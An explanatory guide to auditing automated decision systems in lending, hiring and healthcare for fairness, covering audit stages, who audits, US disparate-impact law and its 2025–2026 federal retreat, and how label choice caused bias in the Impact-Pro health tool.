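# Auditing automated business decisions for fairness and transparency

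## What a fairness audit is and how it proceeds

A fairness audit is a documented check of whether a decision system treats groups of people differently, by how much, and why. Most of these systems are statistical models that companies fit to records of past cases and apply to new ones. Lenders use them to approve or refuse credit, employers to screen applicants, insurers to set prices, and hospitals to pick patients for extra care. In Penn Engineering's *Opening AI's Black Box* (2026), the computer scientist Danaé Metaxa traces the roots of this practice to the 1960s, when social scientists began to test whether employers and lenders were obeying the new civil rights laws.

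Suppose a bank that decides on loan applications has records showing whether each past borrower repaid. That outcome is the *label*, which a model learns to predict. The bank's analysts use these records to fit a model that gives each new applicant a *score* from 0 to 100, an estimate of the percentage chance that the applicant would repay. The bank then sets a *threshold* of 70, lending to everyone who scores 70 or more and refusing everyone else. The model produces the score, but people at the bank choose the threshold, and so decide how many good customers to turn away to avoid bad loans.

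The law forbids lenders from discriminating on characteristics such as race or sex, and people who share such a characteristic form a *protected group*. Suppose that 1,000 people from each of two groups, A and B, apply for a loan, and that the bank knows whether each of them would repay it. A real bank learns this only for the people it accepts, which causes problems later. In group A 800 people would repay, and in group B 600 would. The share of a group that has the outcome in question is its *base rate*, which here is 80% for group A and 60% for group B.

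| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Would repay | 800 | 600 |
| Accepted, would repay | 720 | 450 |
| Accepted, would default | 80 | 50 |
| Refused, would repay | 80 | 150 |
| Refused, would default | 120 | 350 |

An ordinary accuracy test counts correct decisions. The bank decides correctly in 840 cases from group A and 800 from group B, or 82% overall, which alone would give a reviewer little cause for concern. But this total doesn't distinguish between two kinds of error that harm different people. The bank bears most of the loss when it lends to someone who defaults, while the applicant bears most of it when the bank refuses someone who would have repaid. Group B receives 150 of the 230 wrong refusals. The bank refuses 25% of creditworthy applicants from group B, compared with 10% from group A. An audit goes beyond an accuracy test by first breaking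 down the errors by group and kind, then looking for a cause.

The smaller a group is, the less its accuracy affects the average. If group B supplied one applicant in ten, a fall in its accuracy from 80% to 40% would lower overall accuracy by only four points. Model builders have little reason to notice, because the fitting procedure usually optimizes the same average. De-Arteaga, Feuerriegel and Saar-Tsechansky (2022), in *Algorithmic Fairness in Business Analytics*, point out that even a perfectly representative sample can therefore produce a model that favors the majority.

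### Where the audit falls in a data project

Many companies already follow a routine for building models. A widely used one is CRISP-DM, the Cross-Industry Standard Process for Data Mining, which a consortium including the software firm SPSS and the carmaker DaimlerChrysler developed in the late 1990s. In *CRISP-DM 1.0*, Chapman, Clinton and colleagues (2000) divide a project into six phases: business understanding, data understanding, data preparation, modeling, evaluation and deployment. They expect teams to move back and forth between phases and to start again with sharper questions once a model is in use.

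In the evaluation phase, where a fairness check would seem to fit naturally, Chapman and colleagues ask whether the model achieves the business objectives. The cost-benefit analysis they call for at the start compares the project's costs with its benefit to the business. They list legal issues among the project requirements, alongside the schedule, with a reminder to make sure that the team is allowed to use the data. A lender could complete all six phases conscientiously without ever comparing its refusals across groups.

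*Responsible Data Science* (Fleming and Bruce, 2021), a book for analysts and their managers, keeps much of this structure but changes the work done within it. Its five phases are justification, compilation, preparation, modeling and auditing. *Making Data Science Responsible* (Bruce, 2021) summarizes the work of each phase and describes such a framework as an enhanced version of technical rubrics like CRISP-DM.

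In the justification phase, the team explains why the project should exist and anticipates how it could be misused. Some failures begin in this phase, before anyone has fitted a model. The health company Optum sold a tool called Impact-Pro, which providers and insurers could use to find patients who needed more care. The tool in effect predicted future spending on healthcare. African Americans had spent less than equally sick patients from other groups, because fewer of them had insurance and they had poorer access to care, so the tool underestimated their needs. Researchers exposed the flaw in 2019, eighteen years after the launch. Testing the tool's accuracy against spending records would not have caught it, because spending was itself a distorted measure of need.

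In the compilation phase, the team assembles agreed goals, modeling tools, the data, and datasheets, which record how each dataset was gathered and processed and what it is for. In the preparation phase, the team checks whether its cleaning has distorted the data. For example, a bank that discards every application with a gap in the employment history may discard more applications from one group than from another. Modeling proceeds much as it does in CRISP-DM. In the audit that follows, Bruce has the team check the predictions for protected groups and revise the model if necessary. Fleming and Bruce do not treat deployment as a separate phase. They place the audit before it so that the team can find and reduce problems before the model is used.

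The framework has five principles: avoiding harm, fairness, transparency, accountability and privacy. Bruce acknowledges that these settle little by themselves. A refused loan harms the person refused, so "avoid harm" cannot mean that nobody loses. People also disagree about what is fair, which Bruce compares to taxes, where one person wants everyone to pay the same amount and another wants everyone to pay the same share of income. On such questions, the framework provides a checklist of things to consider, and the people running the project have to use their own judgment.

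The audit phase goes from coarse measurements to fine ones. In the book's main worked example, the analysts compare the models' overall performance for each group, then the error rates for each group, then fairness measures, which express one group's rate relative to another's. They then use interpretability methods to estimate how much each input contributes to a prediction, and finally try to reduce the disparities. Fleming followed the same sequence in a 2021 talk, using records of criminal defendants that the news organization ProPublica had released to predict whether a defendant would commit another crime within two years. Fleming fitted two models, a logistic regression (a weighted formula) and a random forest (the combined vote of many decision trees), and their overall accuracy was about the same. Fleming then split the results by race and found that accuracy was lowest for African-Americans.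 Splitting them again by type of error showed that the rate at which one of the models wrongly predicted a new crime was almost four times as high for African-Americans as for Caucasians.

Fleming then gave each group its own threshold to shrink that gap, and the gap did shrink. A second look at the separate groups showed that this was mostly because errors had risen, and had risen more for the other groups than for African-Americans. Someone who looked only at the relative measure would have recorded a success. Fleming was prepared to defend the result if relative fairness was the aim, but the increase in errors was visible only in each group's own error rates. An auditor therefore needs both the relative measure and the error rates for each group.

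### Who audits, and what they can see

Fleming and Bruce write for analysts who audit models they have built. In other audits, the auditor is more independent of the builder. *An External Stability Audit Framework to Test the Validity of Personality Prediction* (2022), a study of hiring software, describes three types. In an internal audit, the company employs the auditors. In a cooperative audit, outsiders and company staff work together. In an external audit, the auditors are fully independent and do not work with the company.

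What auditors can see depends largely on whether they work for the company. Internal auditors can read design documents, examine the training data and interview the engineers. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) explains that external auditors can usually observe only a model's outputs, because companies often protect the data and the intermediate models as trade secrets. In the loan example, an outsider could send applications to the bank and note which ones it accepted, but could not fill in the table above, which requires knowing who would have repaid. Measuring wrong refusals therefore requires either the bank's cooperation or a legal power to compel it.

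Metaxa, a co-author of the 2026 book *Auditing AI*, told Penn Engineering that AI audits are typically done from the outside, without the audited company's consent, whereas a company under financial audit has to hand over its data. Metaxa defines an AI audit as a study made without direct access to the system's internals. Raji and colleagues use the term more broadly, to include audits done entirely inside a firm, so it helps to check which sense an author intends.

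Outside auditors can obtain some of a company's data through data subject access requests, in which individuals use a legal right to get the data a company holds about them. *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (2025) drew on these requests to audit Uber's pay and pricing without the company's consent. The requests avoid some of the limits of observing a system from outside, but only where the law grants the right.

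A firm's cooperation gives auditors better access but raises a concern about their independence. In the summer of 2020, the hiring-software firm pymetrics let a team from Northeastern University examine its candidate-screening service. According to *Algorithm Audits*, a web page on the team's work, the main question was whether the source code applied the four-fifths rule, a US guideline for comparing the rates at which groups pass a selection procedure, in the way the firm's documentation described. That would have been hard to answer without the code. A favorable answer shows that the code applies the rule, but not that the rule is a good test of fairness. The published account, *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* by Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, has four authors from the university and four from pymetrics, so the firm helped write up its own audit.

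The doubt about independence is stronger for internal audits, because a company gains from a good result. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) distinguishes collaborations that lack safeguards against conflicts of interest from audits in which outsiders have access to the system under robust safeguards. Possible safeguards include a ban on selling the client other services, legal liability for false assurance, and government selection of the auditor. An outside auditor with full access and such protections is probably the best arrangement available for decisions as consequential as whether to grant a loan. It also requires the most from the company, which may be why it is not the usual one.

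Access matters at every later step too. *Access Denied* (2025) describes comparing rates between groups as only the first and least invasive part of an assessment. To learn why a gap exists, auditors need the documents that describe how the company built the system and the data behind it.

### The stages of an internal audit

Raji and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, give the most detailed account of how a company can audit its own systems. They propose a team of employees who lead the product team through an audit before launch. External audits tend to happen after a system has already affected people, while an internal team can still advise the company to drop the project. They borrowed much of the method from aerospace, medical devices and finance, and describe the work as "boring, slow, meticulous and methodical". The audit has five stages, each of which produces documents.

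1. *Scoping.* The auditors establish what the system is for and which standards it has to meet. The product team supplies its requirements document and a statement of principles. The auditors write an ethical review of the intended use and an assessment of its social impact, and they hardly touch the system. For the bank, this is the time to settle which legal test applies, such as the rule against disparate impact (a neutral-looking practice that disadvantages a protected group without sufficient justification).

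2. *Mapping.* The auditors record who built and decided what, and interview them. They also begin a failure modes and effects analysis, a tool from safety engineering: a list of the foreseeable ways in which the system could fail, ranked for later testing. The interviews bring out choices that no metric records. Somebody at the bank picked 70 as the threshold and thereby decided how many wrong refusals to accept for each bad loan avoided.

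3. *Collecting artifacts.* The auditors gather the documents that development should have produced, above all datasheets and model cards, which state a model's intended use and its performance for different groups. Often some are missing. The auditors may then require the product team to write them after the fact, or write them themselves.

4. *Testing.* The auditors measure the system's behavior, starting with the risks they ranked highest, and feed it inputs chosen to provoke the failures on their list. They then grade each risk by its likelihood and its severity.

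5. *Reflection.* The auditors compare the results with the standards from the scoping stage and agree on a plan of repairs with the engineers. They also compile a design history file, from which a later reader can reconstruct the main decisions, and a summary report.

Raji and colleagues illustrate the stages with two clients of an imaginary consultancy. One wants a photo booth that takes a picture when people smile. The audit finds that the booth would work poorly for some people, including autistic people and people from cultures with different norms about smiling. The modest remedies are more varied training data and an opt-in screen. The other client wants a tool to screen reports of child abuse, where a false alarm can break up a family and a missed case can lead to a child's death. That company may have to pause or cancel the project. Because both cases are hypothetical, they show which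 documents an audit would produce but not whether a real company would act on them.

The stages also depend on a cooperative employer. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026), which examined the social network from outside with only part of its code, lists the points where it could go no further and an internal team would have consulted engineers or undisclosed settings. However, Raji and colleagues acknowledge that employees have an organizational interest in what they audit, and warn that an audit can turn into reputation management. They present internal audits as a complement to external ones, partly because outside auditors can later use the documents.

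A harder problem at the reflection stage is deciding how small the gap between groups has to be. If auditors report that the bank refuses 25% of creditworthy applicants in one group and 10% in the other, the bank's engineers will want a target. Safety engineers normally define a tolerable level of risk. Raji and colleagues think that similar standards could be developed for ethical risks but do not supply one. The lack of a standard also matters for external audits, since *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* holds that an external audit must give a definite result, such as a pass or a fail, for other people to act on it. Auditors can at least write down the tolerable gap during scoping, before the results give anyone a reason to prefer a particular number.

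For a decision like the bank's, the work then runs in this order:

1. Define the decision, the possible harm and the legal test.
2. Check the data and the label.
3. Find a way to compare groups if nobody recorded group membership.
4. Measure the differences between groups.
5. Choose among fairness measures that conflict.
6. Rule out chance and misleading averages.
7. Test the system with matched applicants.
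8. Find the inputs that cause a disparity.
9. Explain individual decisions to the people affected.
10. Change the model and test it again.
11. Report the results, and repeat the audit after launch.

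## Defining the decision, the harm and the legal test

The bank's results can support opposite verdicts. It accepts 80% of applicants from group A and 50% from group B, which looks like discrimination. But 90% of the accepted applicants in each group would repay, which looks like even-handed lending. Both findings are correct, so auditors who choose a measure after seeing the results can reach whichever verdict they or their client prefer, perhaps without noticing. To prevent this, they should write down the question before anyone computes a result, date it, and give a copy to someone outside the product team.

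### Writing the question

The question "Is the loan model fair?" is too vague to audit, so the auditors have to specify the decision, the stage, the part of the business and the groups they are examining. They also have to specify which error causes the harm and how large a gap will make the company act.

A decision is something that happens to a person, such as a refusal, so a score becomes a decision only when somebody attaches a consequence to it. One application can lead to several decisions. A bank might approve the same share of applicants from two groups and still charge one group more interest, so an audit needs to examine approval and price separately.

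The model usually makes only part of the decision. Loan officers may review refusals and reverse some of them, perhaps more readily for one group. An audit of the model alone would miss this, and an audit of final outcomes alone couldn't show whether the model or the officers had caused a gap, so it is safer to measure both. There is also a legal reason to examine each stage. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), a state agency gave a written test that Black candidates passed at a lower rate than white ones, then promoted a larger share of the Black candidates than of the white ones. The Supreme Court held that the favorable overall result did not excuse the test, because people who failed it had lost their chance of promotion.

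Other people drop out before they leave any record. Regulation B, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) rule that applies the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, restricts what lenders may say to discourage people from applying. In a National Consumer Law Center press release, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, Rouzer (2026) credits the older, broader version of this ban with stopping lenders from keeping branches and marketing out of Black communities. An audit of the bank's 2,000 applications can't detect such exclusion. If advertising or branch locations are in doubt, the audit has to start with them.

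The unit of analysis should be the smallest part of the business that follows a single decision process, such as one job, loan product or branch. A company-wide figure mixes decisions that different people made under different rules. The choice of unit also matters legally, because a mortgage falls under the Fair Housing Act and an ordinary personal loan generally does not.

The relevant statute supplies the list of groups to check. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) lists the Act's prohibited grounds: race, color, religion, national origin, sex, marital status, age, income from public assistance, and the good-faith exercise of consumer credit rights. A lender that checks only race and sex leaves out most of them. The auditors should also decide in advance how small a group can be before its figures are too unreliable to report.

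The harmful error depends on the product. For a fairly priced loan, it is refusing someone who would have repaid. For a very expensive loan, the harm may be in being accepted, and Rouzer complains of lenders who target women with subprime loans. For Impact-Pro, the health tool that underestimated the needs of African American patients, the harmful error was leaving a sick person off the list for extra care.

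Finally, the auditors state the gap that will trigger action and what the action will be. The bank's completed question might look like this.

| Element | The bank's answer |
|---|---|
| Decision | Approve or refuse a personal loan (interest rates audited separately) |
| Stage | The model at a threshold of 70, and the final outcome after officers' review |
| Unit | This loan product, across the bank and then by branch |
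| Groups | Every ground in the Equal Credit Opportunity Act for which the bank has or can estimate data |
| Harmful error | Refusing an applicant who would have repaid |
| Trigger | One group's acceptance rate below 0.8 of the highest group's, or a gap in wrong refusals above 5 percentage points |
| Response | Find the cause, then look for a rule that narrows the gap and apply it to everyone |

The bank's figures breach both limits. Group B's acceptance rate is 0.625 of group A's, and the gap in wrong refusals is 15 points. The bank set the 5-point limit itself, and no statute supplies it. The limit's main merit is that the bank set it before seeing the 15-point gap.

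### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

American law distinguishes two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment is intentional, as when a lender refuses someone or offers worse terms because of a protected characteristic. A company can commit it even with good motives. The separate thresholds that Fleming tried for each racial group would be unlawful in hiring, because the Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers from using different cutoff scores for different races. A lender that leaves race out of its model can still commit disparate treatment. According to Mondaq's *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized*, it does so if it adopts a neutral criterion as a proxy (stand-in) for a protected characteristic.

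Disparate impact, which the Supreme Court recognized in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), requires no intent to discriminate. Duke Power required a high school diploma or a passing score on a general intelligence test. Neither requirement was significantly related to doing the job well, and both excluded Black workers disproportionately. The lower courts had found no intent to discriminate, but the Supreme Court ruled against the company, reasoning that Congress had aimed Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the federal law on job discrimination, at the consequences of employment practices as well as the motives behind them.

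Congress wrote the doctrine into Title VII in 1991. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion from the Justice Department unit that advises the executive branch on the law, describes how a claim now proceeds:

1. *Disparity.* The person complaining shows that a particular practice causes a disparate impact on a protected group.
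2. *Business justification.* The employer shows that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.
3. *Less discriminatory alternative.* The person complaining shows that the employer refuses to adopt another practice that would work equally well with a smaller disparity.

The same argument can be applied to the bank, leaving aside for now whether the law allows it for personal loans. A critic would point out that 80% of group A and 50% of group B clear the threshold of 70. The bank would answer that the score predicts repayment, citing the 90% of accepted borrowers in each group who repay. The critic would then need to offer an alternative, such as a model that also used rent payments, made the bank as much money and refused fewer creditworthy people from group B. An audit that measures only the gap therefore provides evidence for just the first of these three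 steps and can't settle the legal argument.

In *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989), most cannery workers at an Alaskan salmon cannery were nonwhite and most other workers were white. The Supreme Court held that this contrast was not enough, and that the workers had to identify the particular practice responsible for it. In 1991, Congress overrode the part of the ruling that left workers with the burden of persuasion on business justification, but it kept the requirement to identify a specific cause. This gives auditors a strong reason to record results for each stage of the process.

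Trying to avoid disparate impact can lead an employer into disparate treatment. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the fire department of New Haven, Connecticut, gave a promotion exam on which white firefighters did better than others. The city threw out the results because it feared a disparate-impact suit. The Supreme Court held that this was itself disparate treatment, since the city lacked a strong basis in evidence for thinking it would have lost such a suit. The court left employers free to consider, before giving a test, how to design it so that everyone has a fair chance. A company is therefore legally safer if it audits a rule before using it and changes it for everybody than if it discards results after learning who did well.

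### The four-fifths rule

The best-known numerical limit in this field comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies, among them the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and the Justice Department, issued together in 1978. Under the Guidelines, federal enforcement agencies generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is below four-fifths of the highest group's rate.

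Agencies use the four-fifths rule to decide which practices to examine more closely, not to define discrimination. Under the Guidelines, a smaller difference can still count as adverse impact if it is significant in both statistical and practical terms, and a larger one may not if it rests on small numbers. An employer with a ratio of 0.82 may therefore still face a challenge, while one with a ratio of 0.75 has not necessarily broken the law, since it can still justify the practice. The rule was written for employment, so a bank that applies it to loans, as in the table above, is borrowing a convention from another field.

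The Guidelines treat a selection procedure with an adverse impact as discriminatory unless the employer has validated it, which means showing by a formal study that it measures something the job requires. A study can show that scores predict job performance (criterion-related validity), that the test samples the work itself (content validity), or that the test measures a trait the job depends on (construct validity). The Office of Legal Counsel counts 34 "essential" documentation requirements for criterion-related studies, 19 for content studies and 25 for construct studies, and considers that burden unlawful.

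The EEOC may soon rescind its decades-old hiring Guidelines. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that a proposal to rescind them had gone to the White House for review. According to the National Law Review, the commission's regulatory agenda projected final action in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027. The EEOC says its withdrawal would not affect how other agencies interpret and apply the Guidelines, so auditors who cite them should record which agency's version they are relying on and on what date.

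### The federal retreat

The push to withdraw the Guidelines is part of a wider campaign. On April 23, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible" and told agencies to give such cases low priority. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) adds that the order revoked earlier presidential actions approving the theory. According to the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *Trump's Executive Order*, the order also pushed agencies to ask courts to lift injunctions and consent decrees they had already won. The EEOC later stopped investigations based on disparate impact, according to Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact*.

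The CFPB then deleted a statement, in Regulation B since 1977, that Congress intended an "effects test", meaning disparate impact, to apply to lending. It proposed the change in November 2025, received about 64,500 comments, and adopted the rule exactly as proposed in April 2026. The rule took effect on July 21, 2026, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*. It also narrows the ban on discouraging applicants so that it covers only statements of an intent to discriminate, and restricts the special credit programs that for-profit lenders can offer to disadvantaged groups.

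The CFPB argues that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not allow disparate-impact claims because it forbids discrimination "on the basis of" listed characteristics and lacks the language about effects that the Supreme Court relied on when it found disparate-impact liability in other statutes. A 1976 Senate report, written when Congress reenacted the law with more protected groups, supports the opposite reading. It said that courts and agencies were free to look at the effects of a lender's practices, and named *Griggs* as a guide. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* cites fifty years of consistent authority for that reading. The CFPB acknowledges that the Supreme Court has never ruled on the question.

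Two lawsuits challenge the CFPB's changes to its equal credit opportunity rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance sued in May 2026, according to WRE News' *National Fair Housing Alliance Sues CFPB Over Changes to Equal Credit Opportunity* (2026). On October 29, the National Urban League and the Massachusetts Association of Community Development Corporations sued in federal court in Massachusetts. Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* counts this as the second suit against the rule.

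The Office of Legal Counsel's opinion followed on June 9, 2026, at the request of the EEOC's chair. It concludes that the EEOC's guidelines are unconstitutional because they allow liability for unequal effects alone. It would keep disparate impact only as a way to expose likely intentional discrimination, and it interprets the three-step test to fit that purpose. Complainants would need firm proof that the practice itself caused the disparity. Employers would need to show only that the practice reasonably serves a valid purpose, and tests and background checks would count as job-related by default. An alternative would have to be just as effective and no more costly. The bank's threshold would almost certainly survive this version of the test, since a score that predicts repayment is a reasonable way to choose borrowers.

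In August 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices and has brought lending cases against car dealers, gave up disparate-impact claims. It will still bring disparate-treatment claims. Its *Federal Trade Commission Policy Statement Regarding Disparate-Impact Claims and “Unfair Discrimination” Claims* states the agency's view that it never had authority to bring disparate-impact claims, and lists the "4/5 Rule" among suspect statistical methods. The FTC also announced in a press release that it had agreed to modify compliance obligations from earlier cases involving the dealers Napleton, Passport and Coulter.

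None of this repeals a statute. *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (Berry, 2026) notes that neither an agency nor the president can remove disparate impact from Title VII. *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (Crowell & Moring, 2026) warns employers that the June opinion lacks the force of law and that they can still face liability. Federal law in December 2026 is as follows.

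| Decision | Statute | Standing of disparate-impact claims |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring and promotion | Title VII | Written into the statute in 1991 |
| Hiring and promotion, by age | Age Discrimination in Employment Act | Recognized by the Supreme Court in 2005 |
| Housing, including mortgages | Fair Housing Act | Recognized by the Supreme Court in 2015 |
| Other credit | Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Rejected by the CFPB and FTC; accepted by some district courts; no appellate ruling for or against in the FTC's account |

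### The dispute over disparate impact

The federal documents make a serious case against the doctrine. The Office of Legal Counsel argues, with *Ricci* as its main example, that an employer who fears liability for unequal results will try to produce equal ones by making decisions based on race. The FTC adds that this threat never ends, because nearly every requirement affects some group more than others. It cites the law professor Gail Heriot, who had not had to pay out on her offer to give $10,000 to the favorite charity of anyone who could name a job qualification that had mattered in a real case and had no disparate impact on any group. Critics also object to blaming the decision-maker for a gap. Group B's lower base rate, 60% against 80%, might reflect differences in income or employment that the bank did not cause.

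Defenders of disparate impact answer that many exclusions leave no evidence of intent. Free Press' *The FTC Has Joined the Trump Administration's War on Racial Justice* calls disparate impact a key tool against policies that are neutral on their face but discriminatory in effect. Kalpana Kotagal, the only EEOC commissioner appointed by a Democrat, objected to the agency's change of course, citing the growing use of AI hiring tools that can contain biases. Rouzer makes the same argument about lending. The FTC replies that judges have long experience of seeing through pretexts, so disparate-treatment law can catch disguised discrimination.

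That reply is much weaker for a statistical model than for a manager who hides a motive. Nobody had to intend for Impact-Pro to underrate the needs of Black patients, and a search for intent would probably have found none. Under disparate impact, the questions are whether there is a gap, whether the purpose justifies it, and whether something else would work as well. Those questions lead directly to the flaw, which was the use of spending as a measure of need.

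The worry about quotas has some basis, but it depends on how the three steps operate in practice. A firm with a justified rule and no equally good alternative complies with the law whatever its ratio. But if justifying the rule requires a long validation study and perhaps a lawsuit, a cautious firm may find it cheaper to aim for a ratio above 0.8. The Office of Legal Counsel supports its claim about this pressure with court opinions and legal scholarship, but does not count the employers who have responded this way. Its reading of *Griggs* is also strained. It stresses that Duke Power introduced its test requirement on the day Title VII took effect, which does suggest a motive, but the Supreme Court based its decision on consequences and accepted the finding that the company had no discriminatory intent.

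The dispute extends to auditing. The Office of Legal Counsel complains that an employer often cannot know whether it has an adverse impact until it runs a study, and that the Guidelines therefore inject race into nearly every employment practice. Yet it accepts statistics as one piece of evidence from which a court may infer intentional discrimination, so a company that stops measuring will not see what a plaintiff could later prove. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) likewise reports that the opinion does not free employers to stop statistical monitoring. A prudent company would gather evidence for the stricter, traditional version of the test and limit any remedy to changes that apply to all applicants alike, which should be defensible under either reading.

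### States, Europe and private suits

State law may now matter more to an American company than federal enforcement does. The FTC concedes that its statement does not preempt state or local laws, although the National Association of Realtors' *Executive Order Targets Disparate Impact Liability* notes that the 2025 order directed the attorney general to examine whether federal authority overrides some of them. California's regulations on automated hiring systems, which took effect in October 2025, make a company's bias testing, or its failure to test, relevant to a discrimination claim, along with how recent the testing was and how the company responded to the results. Under such a rule, a written audit question that specifies which result triggers a response, and what that response is, provides useful evidence, but ignoring the trigger is damaging. *As feds retreat, California boosts fair-lending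 enforcement* (Place, 2026) reported in September that the state's legislature had also passed a bill to step up enforcement in lending and housing.

State rules change quickly. Colorado passed a law in 2024 requiring companies to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by AI systems in decisions such as lending and hiring, but legislators later delayed its start from February to June 2026. An audit plan should therefore give the version and date of each law it relies on. Some local rules also prescribe the audit itself, as New York City's does for hiring tools.

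The European Union's counterpart to disparate impact is indirect discrimination, in which an apparently neutral rule puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage. Such a rule is unlawful unless a legitimate aim justifies it and the means are appropriate and necessary. The AI Act adds duties for the companies that build and use certain systems, whether or not anyone complains. It classes as high-risk most systems that assess creditworthiness, along with those that screen job applicants or price life and health insurance. Providers must manage risks, examine their training data for possible biases, keep records and allow for human oversight. These duties were originally set to start on August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for systems of this kind, so anyone planning a European product has to state which timetable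 they assume.

Private suits continue whatever agencies choose to enforce, and one of them bears on who is liable for a system bought from a vendor. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, applied for more than a hundred jobs through employers that used Workday's screening software. He received no offers and sued Workday rather than the employers. In July 2024 a federal judge in California allowed the disparate-impact claims to proceed on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent. The judge reasoned that software that recommends some candidates and rejects others does more than carry out the employer's instructions, because it takes part in the hiring decision.

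In May 2025 the same judge let the age claims in *Mobley v. Workday* go forward as a nationwide collective action, so other applicants aged 40 and over could be notified and join. The order was not a finding that Workday had discriminated. The age claims are separate from the federal dispute over race, because the Office of Legal Counsel expressly declined to address disparate impact under the age discrimination statute.

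The ruling on agency does not release the employer, so a company that buys a scoring tool should specify in its audit question who sets the threshold, who can change the model and who holds the applicants' records. Its contract should also give it access to those records, since a vendor has little reason to hand them over once a dispute begins.

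## Checking the data before the model

Auditors should check the records before they test the model. Analysts usually test a model on records from the same source as its training data, so both sets contain the same faults and an accuracy test rarely catches them. Stoyanovich, Howe and Jagadish (2020), in *Responsible Data Management*, compare a dataset to a mirror. Someone who sees only the reflection can't tell whether a distortion comes from the mirror or from the world. Most of the checks below therefore need information from outside the dataset, such as a second measure of the outcome or a count of everyone who applied.

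| Check | How the fault shows itself |
|---|---|
| Does the label measure what the decision is about? | People with equal scores differ by group on another measure of the same thing |
| Who is missing from the sample? | The file has few people from a group, or no outcomes for some of the people the decision affects |
| Are values missing or wrong more often for one group? | Blanks and mistakes are more common in one group's records |
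| Which inputs are proxies? | A model can predict group membership from the other inputs |

### The label

Companies tend to choose a label because they already have it on record. Even "repaid the loan" needs a definition, because a borrower who pays one installment late and then clears the debt may count as a failure at one bank and a success at another. If irregular wages are more common in group B, the stricter definition will count more of that group's good customers as failures, and the model will learn to refuse people like them.

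Impact-Pro, the health tool, remains the best-documented case of a badly chosen label. For *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (*Science*, 2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues had data that outside auditors rarely get: the tool's inputs, its scores, the outcome it predicted and the patients' later health. They studied primary care patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015, of whom 6,079 identified as Black and 43,539 as white. The tool scored each patient from the previous year's insurance claims. The hospital automatically identified patients who scored above the 97th percentile for a program that offered dedicated nurses and extra appointments, and asked doctors to consider enrolling anyone above the 55th.

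The researchers compared Black and white patients who had the same score. The tool predicted costs well for both groups. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 a year and white patients $4,995. But it was a poor measure of health, because Black patients had to be sicker to reach the same score. At the 97th percentile, they had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for white patients.

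Both results hold because Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Everyone in the study had insurance, so a lack of coverage can't explain the difference. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest other causes, including transport, competing demands from work and childcare, distrust of the health system, and the way doctors treat Black patients. The tool did not use race as an input, but predicting cost accurately was enough to produce the bias.

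They then trained three new models on the same inputs, again without race, changing only the label. The table shows which patients each model placed in the top 3% of risk, and what share of all patients' costs and illness that group accounted for.

| Label | Black patients in the top group | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
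| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the label from cost to illness nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the selected group, to 26.7%, though that group accounted for somewhat less spending. People often quote a larger change from the same study, from 17.7% to 46.5%, but it comes from a simulation. The researchers swapped healthier white patients above the cut-off for sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally sick at the cut-off. To do this they used patients' actual health in the year the tool was meant to predict, which no model could know in advance. The 26.7% is therefore a better guide to what a company could achieve by changing the label.

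Doctors' judgment corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled. They would have made up 18.3% if the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores, and 29.2% if it had picked those with the worst predicted health. The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found the same problem. The manufacturer and the researchers then tried a label that combined health with cost, which cut the excess illness among Black patients at equal scores by 84%.

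Later studies suggest that the spending gap extends well beyond one hospital. *Disparities in Health Care Spending and Utilization* compared nearly two million people in three states who were enrolled in Medicaid, the public insurance program for people with low incomes. Black enrollees had lower spending than white enrollees, even when the same professionals treated both, although Black enrollees used emergency departments far more.

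A more accurate model does not solve the problem if it still predicts cost. *A Machine Learning Model to Improve Risk Adjustment Accuracy in Medicare* (Shenfeld, Warrenburg et al., 2026) describes Franklin, a model for setting payments to insurers. Franklin explained 44% of the variation in costs (on a logarithmic scale), against 15% for Medicare's existing formula, and it was also more accurate for Black and Hispanic people. Yet it placed 15.8% of Black beneficiaries in the tenth with the lowest predicted costs, compared with 10.1% under the existing formula. For Hispanic beneficiaries, the figures were 22.9% and 12.2%. Cost is a reasonable label for a payment model, but a hospital that used such scores to choose patients for extra care would probably repeat Impact-Pro's mistake.

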